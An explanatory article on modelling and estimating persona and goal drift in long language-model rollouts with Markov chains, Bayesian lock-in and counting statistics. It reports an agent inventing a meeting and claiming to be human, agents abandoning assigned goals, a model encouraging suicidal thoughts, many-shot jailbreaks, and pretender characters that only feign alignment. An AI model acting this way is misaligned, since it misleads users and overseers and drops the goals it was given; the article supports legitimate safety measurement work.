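# Measuring long-run drift among personas and goals in language model rollouts

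## What persona drift, goal drift and a long-run mixture are

Persona drift and goal drift are changes in how a language model behaves during a single long conversation or task. A language model is a program that reads a text and produces what comes next. Developers train these models to answer like a helpful assistant. Companies also run them as agents, which take actions such as sending emails or editing files and then read the results. Some of these runs last for days or months, and the model's character or goal may have changed by the end.

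Anthropic's *Project Vend* documents a case from a small shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent looked for suppliers, set prices and answered customers on Slack. On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, it described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, the AI evaluation company that ran the experiment with Anthropic. Sarah did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it began sending emails to Anthropic's security staff. In its notes, it then recorded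 a meeting with security that never took place and claimed that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After that it went back to running the shop. Anthropic could not explain what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered.

The agent left its usual character for about a day and came back. If the shop had run for ten years, such episodes might have taken up a steady share of the time, perhaps one day in thirty. They might also have become more frequent, or one might have become permanent. Do changes of persona and goal settle into stable shares of the time in the long run, and can we estimate those shares from much shorter runs?

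### The terms

A *persona* is the character a model presents, which an observer identifies by its traits, values and manner across turns. The *Assistant persona* is the helpful character that a developer trains a model to show by default. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) discusses the view that training leaves the assistant an underspecified fictional character, and that the model fills in the rest from descriptions of many disparate assistants. An operator can assign a different persona, such as a companion or a simulated patient. *Persona drift* is a change during a rollout away from the persona that the developer trained or the operator assigned.

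None of this requires a view on whether a model has a self. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of long programming sessions, uses "persona drift" to mean only a change in observable responses compared with matched reference contexts. When asked about its preferences in a fresh chat, one of the models tested denied having any. After a long coding session, it named Python as its favourite programming language and gave reasons. That is a much smaller departure than the blue blazer case, and whether it counts as leaving the Assistant persona depends on how broadly the observer defines that persona.

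*Goal drift* is a change during a rollout away from the goal an agent was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment portfolio with an instruction such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in it. The agents then received emails and news articles that argued for profit instead. The researchers judged each agent's goal by its trades and made no claims about its internal states. An agent's goal can change without its persona changing, and the reverse. A courteous, careful portfolio manager may still buy the wrong stocks, and the shop agent kept offering to deliver goods to customers while it claimed to be a man in a blazer.

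A *rollout* is one complete run of a model, as a conversation or as an agent taking actions. A *turn* is one response of the model, or one step of an agent, within a rollout. Authors count turns differently, which changes any rate per turn. One session in Ding and colleagues' collection has 1,242 turns counting the user's turns and 9,643 counting the agent's steps, so the same amount of drift would give a rate nearly eight times as high on the first count.

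The *context* is the text a model reads when it produces its next output, including its own earlier outputs. Its length is limited, and the shop agent kept notes because the shop's full history would not have fitted. Many coding agents rely on *compaction*, which replaces a long context with a shorter summary so that the rollout can continue. Of the 57 sessions that Ding and colleagues collected, 42 contained at least one compaction.

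### Why earlier outputs affect later ones

In an ordinary rollout, the model stays the same and only the context changes. Each reply becomes part of that context, so an out-of-character reply can affect the next one. Training rewards a model for continuing a text in a likely way, and a speaker who has just claimed to be human is likely to keep claiming it. *Carryover* is the effect of a behaviour in one turn on the chance of the same behaviour in the next.

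*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this on a task with unambiguous right answers. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number in a list and added it to a running total. The researchers then edited the history so that a chosen fraction of the model's past answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and this effect was no smaller in larger models. But the earlier errors did not affect models that reason at length before answering.

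It is unclear how widely that exemption applies. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared accuracy on the same problems with and without an earlier wrong answer in the context. For GPT-4.1, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.13, so its accuracy on a problem without the wrong answer barely predicted its accuracy with it. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the correlation was 0.73. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent agents kept to their goals under pressure in a stock-trading simulation, but often continued the drift when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted.

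*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) studies refusing a request, flattering the user's opinion and stating falsehoods, which are somewhat closer to personas than arithmetic errors are. A model that did one of these in one turn was generally more likely to do it again in the next, and the effect was strongest for refusals. It largely disappeared when the questions jumped between unrelated topics, so some of what looks like a lasting character may depend on the conversation staying on one topic.

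*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports the hypothesis of a different mechanism, in which the growing conversation progressively outweighs the system prompt, the opening instructions where operators usually set the persona. For example, a 500-word prompt is half of a 1,000-word context but half a percent of a 100,000-word one. If the hypothesis is right, the chance of drifting depends on how long the rollout has lasted, whatever the model did in the previous turn. A statistical model with fixed chances accommodates carryover more easily than a chance that rises with length.

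### Two states and two chances

The simplest model of leaving and returning gives each turn one of two labels, "Assistant persona" or "other persona". Such a label is a *state*. Let *a* be the chance, per turn, that a rollout in the Assistant persona moves to the other persona, and *b* the chance that a rollout in the other persona moves back. A transition matrix sets out the possibilities:

| | Next turn: Assistant | Next turn: other |
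|---|---|---|
| **This turn: Assistant** | 1 − *a* | *a* |
| **This turn: other** | *b* | 1 − *b* |

This is a *Markov chain*, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. It only approximates a language model, whose input includes far more than the label of its last turn. Simhi and colleagues found that behaviour two and three turns back still had some influence, though much less than behaviour in the previous turn.

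Suppose a large number of rollouts run side by side, and a share *p* of them is in the other persona. In the next turn, (1 − *p*)*a* of all rollouts leave the Assistant persona and *pb* return to it. The share stops changing when the two flows are equal, which happens at

*p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

The *long-run mixture*, which textbooks call the stationary distribution, consists of this share and the remaining 1 − *p*. When both chances are above zero and below one, the process approaches this mixture from any starting point, and a single rollout that runs long enough also spends these shares of its turns in the two states.

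How fast it gets there depends on the sum of the two chances. Each turn multiplies the remaining distance to the long-run share by 1 − *a* − *b*. For rollouts that start in the Assistant persona, the expected share in the other persona after *t* turns is

*p*(*t*) = *a* / (*a* + *b*) × [1 − (1 − *a* − *b*)^*t*].

Simhi and colleagues express the same thing as the sum of the matrix's diagonal, which is 2 − *a* − *b*. A sum of 1 means that the previous turn has no effect on the next, and a sum close to 2 means that states persist and the influence of the starting state fades slowly.

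Suppose there are three invented models. Model 1 has a 0.02 chance per turn of leaving the Assistant persona and, once outside it, a 0.18 chance per turn of returning. For Model 2, these chances are 0.002 and 0.018. In the long run, both models spend 10% of turns outside the Assistant persona, since 0.02/(0.02 + 0.18) and 0.002/(0.002 + 0.018) both equal 0.10. Model 3 has the same chance of leaving as Model 2 but never returns.

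| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving, per turn | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Chance of returning, per turn | 0.18 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Share outside at turn 20 | 9.9% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Share outside at turn 200 | 10.0% | 9.8% | 33.0% |
| Long-run share outside | 10% | 10% | 100% |

In the long run, the two models spend equal time outside the persona. A 20-turn test estimates this share about right for Model 1 but makes Model 2 look three times as stable. Averaging over all 20 turns instead of looking at the last one makes the comparison more misleading, with 8.0% for Model 1 and 1.9% for Model 2. The models would also feel different to a user, because an episode outside the persona lasts between five and six turns on average for Model 1 and about 56 for Model 2.

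The *mixing time* is the number of turns needed before the starting point has almost no influence, and it depends on the threshold chosen for "almost". If the expected share must come within one percentage point of its long-run value from either starting state, Model 1 needs 21 turns and Model 2 needs 223. The results of a test shorter than the mixing time partly reflect where the rollouts began, and running more rollouts does not remove that error. Estimating *a* and *b* themselves can help if the test records enough departures and returns.

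In Model 3 the other persona is an *absorbing state*, a state that a process never leaves once it has entered. At turn 20 Models 2 and 3 differ by about half a percentage point, and a test that recorded only the final state would need thousands of rollouts to tell them apart. Yet one of them ends up outside the Assistant persona a tenth of the time and the other always. (With several absorbing personas, different rollouts can settle in different ones, which is *lock-in*.)

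Observation alone can rarely establish that a state is absorbing. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* describes an Andon Labs experiment in which Gemini 3.1 Pro put the phrase "Stay in the manifest" into 99 percent of its broadcasts for 84 days in a row. Over 84 days, an absorbing state would look the same as one that lasts a year on average. The chances of leaving a state and returning to it are also specific to one model in one set-up. Anthropic upgraded the shop agent for the second phase of its project, and the new version may not leave and return at the old rates.

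### Gradual drift, switching and loss of ability

A two-state description suits the shop agent, which either claimed to be human or did not, but other changes look more like movement along a scale. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity was from that of its Assistant persona at each turn of a conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress. The model moved away from the persona as the conversation went on and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Drift measured on a scale can also have a long-run level. *Drift No More?* (2025) treats divergence from a reference model that keeps to the goal as a bounded random process that hovers around an equilibrium level instead of growing forever.

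An average score cannot distinguish gradual drift from switching. Ding and colleagues had a second language model score each response from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). A model that scores 3 on nine responses out of ten and 0 on the tenth averages 2.7, and so does a model that scores 3 on seven and 2 on the other three. Only the first model ever fully leaves its persona. Telling the two apart requires the individual scores and their order.

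Some definitions of drift assume how it develops over time. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* calls the divergence "progressive", whereas Ding and colleagues often found it already present at the earliest point they measured, with no steady growth afterwards. *Best Friends, Not Forever* (Wu, 2026), a study of AI companions, distinguishes "persona collapse", the loss of a role or its boundaries, from erosion that may be gradual or recurrent. A two-state chain with a chance of return describes recurrent erosion.

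Loss of ability is different from drift, though it can produce the same symptoms. An agent told to cut emissions may buy an oil company because it has adopted profit as its goal, or because it has confused one company with another. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites evidence that longer context alone lowers performance, separately from any effect of earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues saw both effects in their addition task. Even with every past answer corrected, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value, so the model's own mistakes did not cause that part of the decline.

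Studies of personas need a similar control. Ding and colleagues replaced the real coding session with meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure, asked the same questions after both, and counted only the difference as drift. This removes the effect of length, but the remaining difference can't be attributed to the particular session, because unrelated sessions and shuffled text shifted the answers about as much. Wu tested the companions' persona separately from their recall of the conversation. The companions answered the recall questions correctly only 44.4% of the time on average. A companion that forgets what its user said last week may still be in character, but a single "consistency" score would count the lapse as drift.

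## Whether theory says a long rollout must settle into a fixed mixture

A two-state chain settles into a long-run mixture because its chances of switching between states never change. In a language model, the chances of switching personas depend on everything in the context, so this argument doesn't show that a long rollout must settle. But there is a proof that it must if we treat whole contexts, instead of personas, as the states.

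*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model that runs on its own output, with no user. The model's context holds at most *K* tokens, which are words or word fragments from its vocabulary. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one token using those probabilities and adds it to the end of the context. Once the context is full, the oldest token drops out each time a new one is added. The model reads only the context, so the probabilities of the possible next contexts depend only on the present one. The contexts therefore form a Markov chain, with one state for every possible text of up to *K* tokens.

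A chain with finitely many states has exactly one long-run mixture if it has only one closed group, meaning a set of states that the chain cannot leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. With several closed groups, where a rollout ends up can depend on where it starts. A language model's full contexts form its only closed group. A full context never becomes shorter, and softmax, the function that produces the probabilities, gives every token a chance above zero, so the model can replace any full context with any other text of *K* tokens in *K* steps. For the same reason, the chain cannot get stuck in a cycle, such as visiting some contexts only at even steps, that would keep the shares of contexts from converging. The rollout therefore approaches the same mixture whatever the prompt. If a fixed rule assigns each context a persona, the shares of the personas settle too.

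### Where deployed models break the conditions

Many applications do not sample from all tokens. Greedy sampling, for example, always takes the most likely token, which makes the rollout deterministic. Since there are finitely many contexts, one eventually recurs, and the rollout then repeats the same cycle forever. Two prompts can lead to different cycles, so a single mixture no longer describes all rollouts.

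Truncated sampling discards unlikely tokens, for example everything outside the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. Suppose the context is one word repeated, and the model gives that word a 97% chance of coming next. With all tokens allowed, the rollout leaves the loop after about 33 steps on average. Under the 95% rule, the repeated word is the only token left, so the loop becomes an absorbing state. A model with truncated sampling may still have a unique mixture, but this no longer follows from the softmax.

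A more basic problem is that rollouts can end. "Finished" is then an absorbing state, and in the long run a rollout spends all its time there. We can still calculate the share of turns before the end that fall outside the Assistant persona, but it depends on the starting state. In the earlier example, Model 2 had a long-run share of 10%. If each turn also has a 1% chance of being the last, rollouts average 100 turns, and only about 6.7% of all turns fall outside the persona, because many rollouts end before the influence of their starting state fades.

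With compaction, the contexts still form a Markov chain if the model samples each summary from its context alone, because the summary is then one more random step from one context to the next. If the sampling allows every token, any summary can follow any context, so there is still a single mixture, though not the same one as for a sliding window. But if the software carries the system prompt over word for word, as it typically does, rollouts with different system prompts never reach each other's contexts, and each prompt has its own mixture. These separate mixtures are probably more useful to an operator, because in the proof's sliding window the system prompt eventually drops out and an assigned persona stops having any influence.

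The context does not include users or an agent's files. One can add the files to the state, but a store that keeps growing, like the urn used later to model memory, has no finite set of states to return to.

### How long the guarantee takes to apply

Zekri and colleagues also bound the speed of convergence. After *n* steps, with *n* at least *K*, the chance of being in any given context differs from its long-run value by at most

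(1 − 2ε)^(⌊*n*/*K*⌋ − 1),

where ⌊*n*/*K*⌋ is *n*/*K* rounded down and ε is the smallest chance of getting from one full context to another in *K* steps.

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 100,000 tokens allow 100,000^100,000 = 10^500,000 full contexts. The chances of reaching them add up to 1, so the smallest chance is no larger than 10^−500,000. The bound therefore takes at least 2 × 10^500,005 tokens to fall to 1%. A model that had written a thousand tokens per second since the Big Bang would have produced about 4 × 10^20 tokens.

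Real models may not need that long. If a model ignores its context and picks every token uniformly at random, its starting point stops mattering after exactly *K* tokens, when the last of the prompt drops out of the context, yet ε is still 10^−500,000 and the bound is just as large. The theorem establishes that a mixture exists but gives almost no information about whether a rollout of a thousand turns comes near it.

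Even a very small model can be slow to reach its long-run mixture. Zekri and colleagues trained one with a vocabulary of two digits and a context of three, which gives 14 states, and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. The model reached its long-run mixture after about 30 steps at temperature 2 and about 300 at temperature 1, but at 0.2 it had not reached it after a million. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises the odds between two tokens to the fifth power, so odds of 1 to 99 become about 1 to 9.5 billion. Any departure that depends on such an unlikely token practically stops happening. Temperature can also change the mixture itself, so a share measured at one temperature may not hold at another.

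### From contexts to personas

Nobody can estimate transition probabilities among 10^500,000 contexts, so researchers group the contexts under a few labels, such as "Assistant persona" and "other persona". The sequence of labels may not be a Markov chain, even though the sequence of contexts is. It is guaranteed to be one from any starting context only if all contexts with the same label have the same total probability of moving to each of the other labels. This condition is called lumpability, and there is no particular reason to expect personas to satisfy it.

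Suppose a model has a 1% chance per turn of leaving the Assistant persona. Half of the departures are jokes, from which it has a 50% chance per turn of returning. The other half are entrenched, and the chance is 1%. A judge labels both "other persona". On the first turn after a departure, the average chance of returning is 25.5%. Among episodes that have survived five more turns, nearly all are entrenched, and the average chance is 2.6%. The probability of the next label therefore depends on how long the episode has lasted as well as on the current label.

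The error in the long-run share can be large. Episodes last 51 turns on average (2 for the jokes and 100 for the rest) and stretches in the Assistant persona last 100, so the model spends 51/151, or about 34%, of its turns outside that persona. An observer who took 25.5% as the constant chance of returning would calculate 3.8%. The two-state formula gives the right answer if the observer averages the return chance over very long rollouts, because departures from the Assistant persona and returns to it must still balance, but short rollouts miss most of the long episodes.

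Wyss (2025), in *How to Tame Your LLM*, proposes to derive the groups from the dynamics instead of choosing labels. Wyss treats a model's internal states as points in a continuous space and looks for the patterns that fade most slowly as the rollout proceeds. In the two-state chain, the only pattern that fades is multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b* at each step. Wyss proves that a finite number of slow patterns divides the space into finitely many "basins". But the proof assumes that a stationary distribution exists and that the process is ergodic, meaning that a long run visits every region in its long-run proportion, so it can't be used to show whether rollouts settle. The basins also don't have to match personas, since a slow pattern might instead separate English from French.

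### Switching and lock-in

Under the two-state chain, a rollout keeps switching, and one long rollout shows the same shares as many rollouts at a late turn.

In a rival description, the persona never switches. The prompt leaves open which persona the text comes from, and the model's own replies gradually resolve the question. Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) propose a version of this description in *R2A*, where the task and instructions give each possible persona a probability and a single persona then governs the complete output. They use it to explain why the same persona prompt helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Their version also implies that the persona would stay the same however long the rollout ran.

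Let *w* be the weight on the other persona given the text so far. Let *A*(*x*) and *B*(*x*) be the chances that the Assistant persona and the other persona would produce the reply *x*. The model produces it with the blended chance

*m*(*x*) = (1 − *w*)*A*(*x*) + *w**B*(*x*).

The reply then becomes part of the context and counts as evidence. Bayes' rule, which raises the weight of whichever hypothesis predicted the evidence better, gives the new weight

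*w*′ = *w**B*(*x*) / *m*(*x*).

The expected new weight is the sum, over all replies, of *w*′ times the chance *m*(*x*) of the reply that leads to it. The *m*(*x*) cancels, which leaves *w* times the sum of all *B*(*x*). That sum is 1, so the expected value of *w*′ is *w*. A quantity with this property is called a *martingale*. Its average over many rollouts stays the same, although it changes within each one.

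For example, suppose the Assistant persona starts with a weight of 90% and sounds irritated in 10% of replies, while the other persona starts with a weight of 10% and sounds irritated in 50%. The model's next reply then has a 14% chance of sounding irritated. If it does, the other persona's weight rises to 35.7%, and if it doesn't, the weight falls to 5.8%. The expected weight after the reply is still 10%.

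A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1. It can settle only at 0, at 1, or where the two personas would write the same things, because anywhere else new replies keep changing it. If the personas remain different enough, each rollout settles permanently in one of them. The other persona's average weight across rollouts stays at 10%, so one rollout in ten settles in that persona. In a rollout that settles in the Assistant persona, the odds against the other one grow by a factor of about 1.45 per turn, so its weight falls from 10% to 0.1% in about 13 turns.

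| | Repeated switching | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Late turn, share of rollouts in the other persona | 10% | 10% |
| One long rollout, share of turns in the other persona | 10% | 0% or 100% |
| Influence of the prompt | fades | decides the 10% |

The average over rollouts can't distinguish the two descriptions, so researchers have to follow individual rollouts to see whether any come back. Even an apparent departure is inconclusive, because lock-in produces exactly the same texts as drawing a persona once at the start and keeping it. A first strange reply at turn 40 may come from a persona that was present from the start.

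The derivation depends on the model drawing its replies from the same blend it uses to interpret them. A user's messages do not come from this blend, so they can push the average weight in either direction. That may explain the drift with a distressed user in *The Assistant Axis*. Low temperature also shifts the average weight, towards the already dominant persona. If temperature acted on whole replies, a setting of 0.5 would cut the chance of an irritated reply in the example from 14% to 2.6%, and the expected weight on the other persona would fall from 10% to 6.6% in a single turn.

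Bayesian inference does not lead to lock-in if the personas themselves can change, as characters in novels do. Suppose that after each reply the Assistant persona turns into the other persona with probability *a*, and the other turns back with probability *b*. The expected weight on the other persona then moves from *w* to *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*w*, the same rule as for the two-state chain, and it approaches *a*/(*a* + *b*). So whether rollouts lock in depends on whether the model has learned to expect characters to stay the same.

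There is some evidence for the Bayesian premise. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial processes, each with a hidden state that keeps switching. A linear formula recovered the ideal Bayesian probabilities of the hidden states from a model's internal activity, with a fit (R²) that peaked between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced that part of the activity with values for an unrelated set of probabilities, the model's predictions became much worse. The models' final predictions were less impressive, with Qwen3.5-9B typically about as accurate as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters. The researchers also supplied the letters, so the experiment doesn't show what a model infers from its own replies. But it does suggest that these models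 can track a changing hidden state, as switching requires.

### The Waluigi argument

Cleo Nardo argued in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) that lock-in favors bad characters, and that any conversation will end in one if it goes on long enough. The effect is named after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of the Nintendo hero Luigi. A prompt that describes a polite and obedient assistant fits both a character who really is polite and one who only pretends to be, and Nardo treats the model's output as a roughly Bayesian blend of the two. Because the pretender is polite too, a polite reply never rules him out, whereas one rude reply permanently rules out the sincere character. Nardo's evidence was that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, became rude or rebellious in a number of published conversations and never became polite again.

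Commenters noticed that the martingale contradicts this conclusion. One reply to *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes a sincere character who always writes "A" and a pretender who writes "A" or "B" with equal chances. Both start with a weight of 50%. Each "A" doubles the odds in favour of the sincere character, so after ten of them the pretender's weight is 1/1,025. The chance of a "B" shrinks so fast that half of all rollouts never contain one, so a switch is not inevitable, even though it is one-way, as Nardo said.

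Other commenters defended the argument by pointing out that a model's context drops old text. If the context holds only the last ten letters, the pretender's weight can't fall below 1/1,025, so a "B" must eventually come, after 2,050 letters on average. This is correct, but bad behaviour drops out of the context too. After a "B", the pretender still writes "A" half of the time. It takes 2,046 letters on average to get ten "A"s in a row, which pushes the last "B" out of the context and returns the weight to 1/1,025. In the long run the context contains a "B" almost exactly half of the time, which matches the pretender's starting weight. A finite context therefore replaces lock-in with slow switching, as the theorem about contexts requires.

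Nardo's argument for an inevitable one-way collapse depends on forgetting and on the assumption that a pretender, once exposed, never again behaves well for long enough to clear the context. A character who wrote only "B" after the first "B" would satisfy this assumption. The Sydney conversations are weak evidence for it, because they were short and people collected them as examples of bad behaviour. The shop agent that claimed to wear a blazer did return to its job. In the replies, Nardo withdrew the claim of inevitability and described bad characters, and other traps such as repeating one word endlessly, as "approximately-absorbing".

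Forgetting also seems too slow to explain Sydney. With 20 remembered letters in the example, the average wait for a "B" is 2.1 million letters. The user is a more likely cause of an early switch, because provocations count as evidence. Still, the argument leaves a worry about pretenders who rarely give themselves away. If one misbehaves in only one turn in a thousand, a hundred good turns lower its weight from 50% to just 47.5%, so a test of that length provides very little evidence about such a character.

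### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic (2026), gives the fullest statement of the Bayesian view. Pre-training teaches a model to continue the words of many characters. Post-training then rewards helpful answers, which raises the weight of the characters who would give them. The result is a distribution over versions of the Assistant, which each conversation shifts further. Marks and colleagues use this account to explain many-shot jailbreaks, which are prompts full of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. In their view, the examples are overwhelming evidence that the present Assistant complies too.

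*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes earlier accounts as treating the characters as passing products of role-play. The newer view posits a default persona, which would give the Assistant a high starting weight in every rollout. That would make departures rare, but it doesn't imply that a rollout returns to the Assistant after one. Marks and colleagues say that the Assistant need not be the same across contexts, but they do not say whether it can change back and forth within one. If each rollout has a fixed persona, their account implies lock-in. If the language model has learned from its training text that characters change, their account implies switching but does not determine the rates.

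Most of the evidence in *The Persona Selection Model* concerns training. For instance, a model that other researchers trained to use archaic bird names also answered unrelated questions as if it lived in the 19th century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states. In the comments on the paper, one critic objected that much of the evidence would have fitted the theory equally well if the results had been the opposite. If training on insecure code had not made models malicious, one could have said that most people who write insecure code are just careless. Marks disputed this, and the critic conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away. The objection is stronger for long rollouts, because persona selection is compatible with both a permanent departure and a quick recovery. Testing the theory there would require predicting the return rate in advance.

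Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour personas explain, and the alternatives they discuss have different consequences for drift. The Bayesian analysis above best fits the "operating system" view, in which the model only simulates characters and has no aims of its own. On the "router" view, post-training adds a simple mechanism that selects personas. In one of their examples, a model generally answers as Alice, who knows about recent events, but switches to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, for questions about the 2024 Olympics. Bob's long-run share of the answers is then the share of questions about the Olympics, so it depends on what users ask. A router that selected whichever persona keeps a user engaged might instead settle on a different persona for each user.

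On the "narrative" view, the model continues a story in which the Assistant is a character, possibly one who starts out helpful and becomes corrupt. The chance of leaving the Assistant persona then depends on how far the story has progressed, so a constant rate estimated from the first 20 turns would be misleading. On the most pessimistic view, the model has alien goals and only plays the Assistant, and it might stop in circumstances unlike any in training. The frequency of ordinary departures would not predict this. Marks and colleagues see little sign that this view is true of current models, whose output outside the chat format mostly resembles that of models without post-training.

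They found one exception that bears on the martingale. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss decides between a harmless probability problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water supply. The model completed the message with the harmless outcome 88% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time. Before post-training, the model typically gave both outcomes of such tosses about equal chances. So the post-trained model's preferences influence what it writes even outside the Assistant's turns, which means it does not simply predict text. If the same bias affects its own replies in a long rollout, the average weight on the Assistant persona would rise over time instead of staying constant.

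One commenter expected large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, to distort the Assistant until it no longer resembles any character in the training text. Marks and colleagues consider this possible, though they did not notice persona selection becoming a worse guide during 2025, when developers considerably expanded such training. If the Assistant does change this much, a list of states based on familiar human characters might omit the state the model is in most of the time.

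## How switching rates and long-run shares are estimated

The formula for the long-run mixture uses switching rates, which researchers have to estimate from recorded rollouts that are usually much shorter than the period they care about. Chemists face the same problem with proteins. They can simulate a molecule for a few microseconds, but want to know how much time it spends in each shape over far longer periods. For more than two decades they have used *Markov state models*, Markov chains with rates estimated by counting moves between groups of similar shapes. Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *LiveCoMS Roundtable*, collect the views of specialists in these models, who still disagree about how best to build one.

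### Counting switches

The first step is to choose the states. Two states have two switching rates, five have 20 and ten have 90, so a study that observes only 20 switches can hardly estimate the rates for more than two or three states. Some chemists use tens of thousands of states, but they have enormous sets of simulations from which to estimate the rates.

Next, each turn needs a label. A judge can read the turns, or software can search them for telltale phrases. Researchers can also put the same probe to the model at chosen turns. In simulated advice conversations, Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, asked about a persona's concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation and again during it. A probe can disturb the rollout, unless researchers ask it in a copy that they then discard. (If they measure a distance instead of assigning a label, a regression of each distance on the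 previous one replaces the counting below.)

Suppose 40 rollouts start in the Assistant persona and each contains 100 turns whose next turn is also known. The counts are:

| | Next turn: Assistant | Next turn: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **This turn: Assistant** | 3,788 | 12 | 3,800 |
| **This turn: other** | 8 | 192 | 200 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the transition matrix. The chance of leaving is *a* = 12/3,800, or 0.32% per turn, and the chance of returning is *b* = 8/200, or 4%. These are maximum-likelihood estimates, the values that make the observed record most probable. For departures, the probability of the record is proportional to *a*^12 × (1 − *a*)^3,788, which is largest at *a* = 12/3,800. *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains* (Anderson and Goodman, 1957) presents the theory for repeated runs of one chain, and lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University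 contain a derivation of the same division for any number of states.

The estimated long-run share outside the Assistant persona is 0.0032/(0.0032 + 0.04), or 7.3%. The raw share is 200/4,000, or 5%. Most of this gap comes from starting in the Assistant persona. A chain with these rates that starts there would spend an average of 5.6% of its first 100 turns outside that persona.

### How precise the estimate is

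The precision depends on the 20 switches much more than on the 4,000 turns. Since *p*/(1 − *p*) = *a*/*b*, the log-odds of the long-run share are ln *a* − ln *b*, which is −2.54 here. For rare events, the standard error of the logarithm of a rate is about one over the square root of the number of events. The standard error of the difference is therefore about

√(1/12 + 1/8) = 0.46.

The approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimated log-odds, from −3.43 to −1.64, or shares of 3% to 16%. With fifteen times as many rollouts and the same rates, the interval would shrink to about 6% to 9%.

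The calculation treats the switches as independent, which may be wrong. Suppose twelve rollouts each left the Assistant persona once. Eight returned after two turns, and the other four stayed outside for their last 46 counted turns. The totals are the same as before, but those four rollouts account for 184 of the 200 turns outside. A formula that compares whole rollouts instead of single switches gives an interval of about 2% to 22%.

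The bootstrap is another way to treat each rollout as one unit. It draws 40 rollouts at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and recalculates the long-run share. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) resamples whole runs in this way for Markov chains fitted to the logs of AI agents.

Such intervals do not account for errors from the choice of states or the Markov assumption. For a protein model in *Efficient maximum likelihood parameterization of continuous-time Markov processes* (2015), changing the time lag used to count transitions shifted the results by much more than their error bars.

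### When nobody sees a switch

Suppose an agent runs for 100,000 steps without leaving its persona. If the chance of leaving is *r* per step, the chance of seeing no departure in *n* steps is (1 − *r*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so the 95% upper bound on *r* is about 3/100,000, or one departure per 33,000 steps. An agent that takes 10,000 steps a day could still leave its persona every three or four days.

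The long-run share has no such bound, because the run contains no information about how long a stay outside would last. If departures occur at the upper bound, the share depends on the chance of returning as follows:

| Chance of returning, per step | Average stay outside | Long-run share outside |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25 steps | 0.07% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 steps | 2.9% |
| 0.003% | 33,000 steps | 50% |
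| 0 | permanent | 100% |

Many programs add a small number to every count so that no estimated chance is exactly zero, which can conceal this gap. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* adds 1. With two states, this would give our run a return chance of one half, based entirely on the added counts, and a long-run share of 0.002%.

The bound also assumes that every rollout has the same constant rate. If some rollouts are prone to drift and others are not, a single run without drift is a sample of one, compatible at the 5% level with up to 95% of rollouts drifting. Someone also has to label every step. A judge who reads every thousandth step gets only 100 observations and would miss most 25-step episodes.

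In the roundtable by Zuckerman and colleagues, Vincent Voelz describes the same difficulty for a moderately stable protein whose unfolded form is 5,000 times rarer than its folded one. Even if the protein refolds within a microsecond on average, seeing it unfold once takes about five milliseconds of simulation. Chemists therefore often bias their simulations towards rare states and correct for the bias afterwards.

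### Labelling mistakes hide persistence

Model 2 from the earlier example has a 0.2% chance of leaving the Assistant persona on each turn, a 1.8% chance of returning, and a long-run share outside of 10%. Suppose a judge mislabels 5% of turns in the model's rollouts at random. Counting the judge's labels then gives a 5.7% chance of leaving, a 35% chance of returning, and a 14% share outside. Stays outside seem to last about three turns instead of 56. This happens because a single mistake during a long stretch in the Assistant persona looks like a departure followed by a return, and such mistakes are far more common here than real departures.

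A 5% error rate is realistic. Simhi and colleagues checked 900 responses by hand and found that their phrase matching had mislabelled 6.5%. If those mistakes were random, the carryover in their conversations was stronger than they measured. A judge who sees the whole conversation may instead make carryover look stronger than it is, by continuing to call a model out of character after one odd reply.

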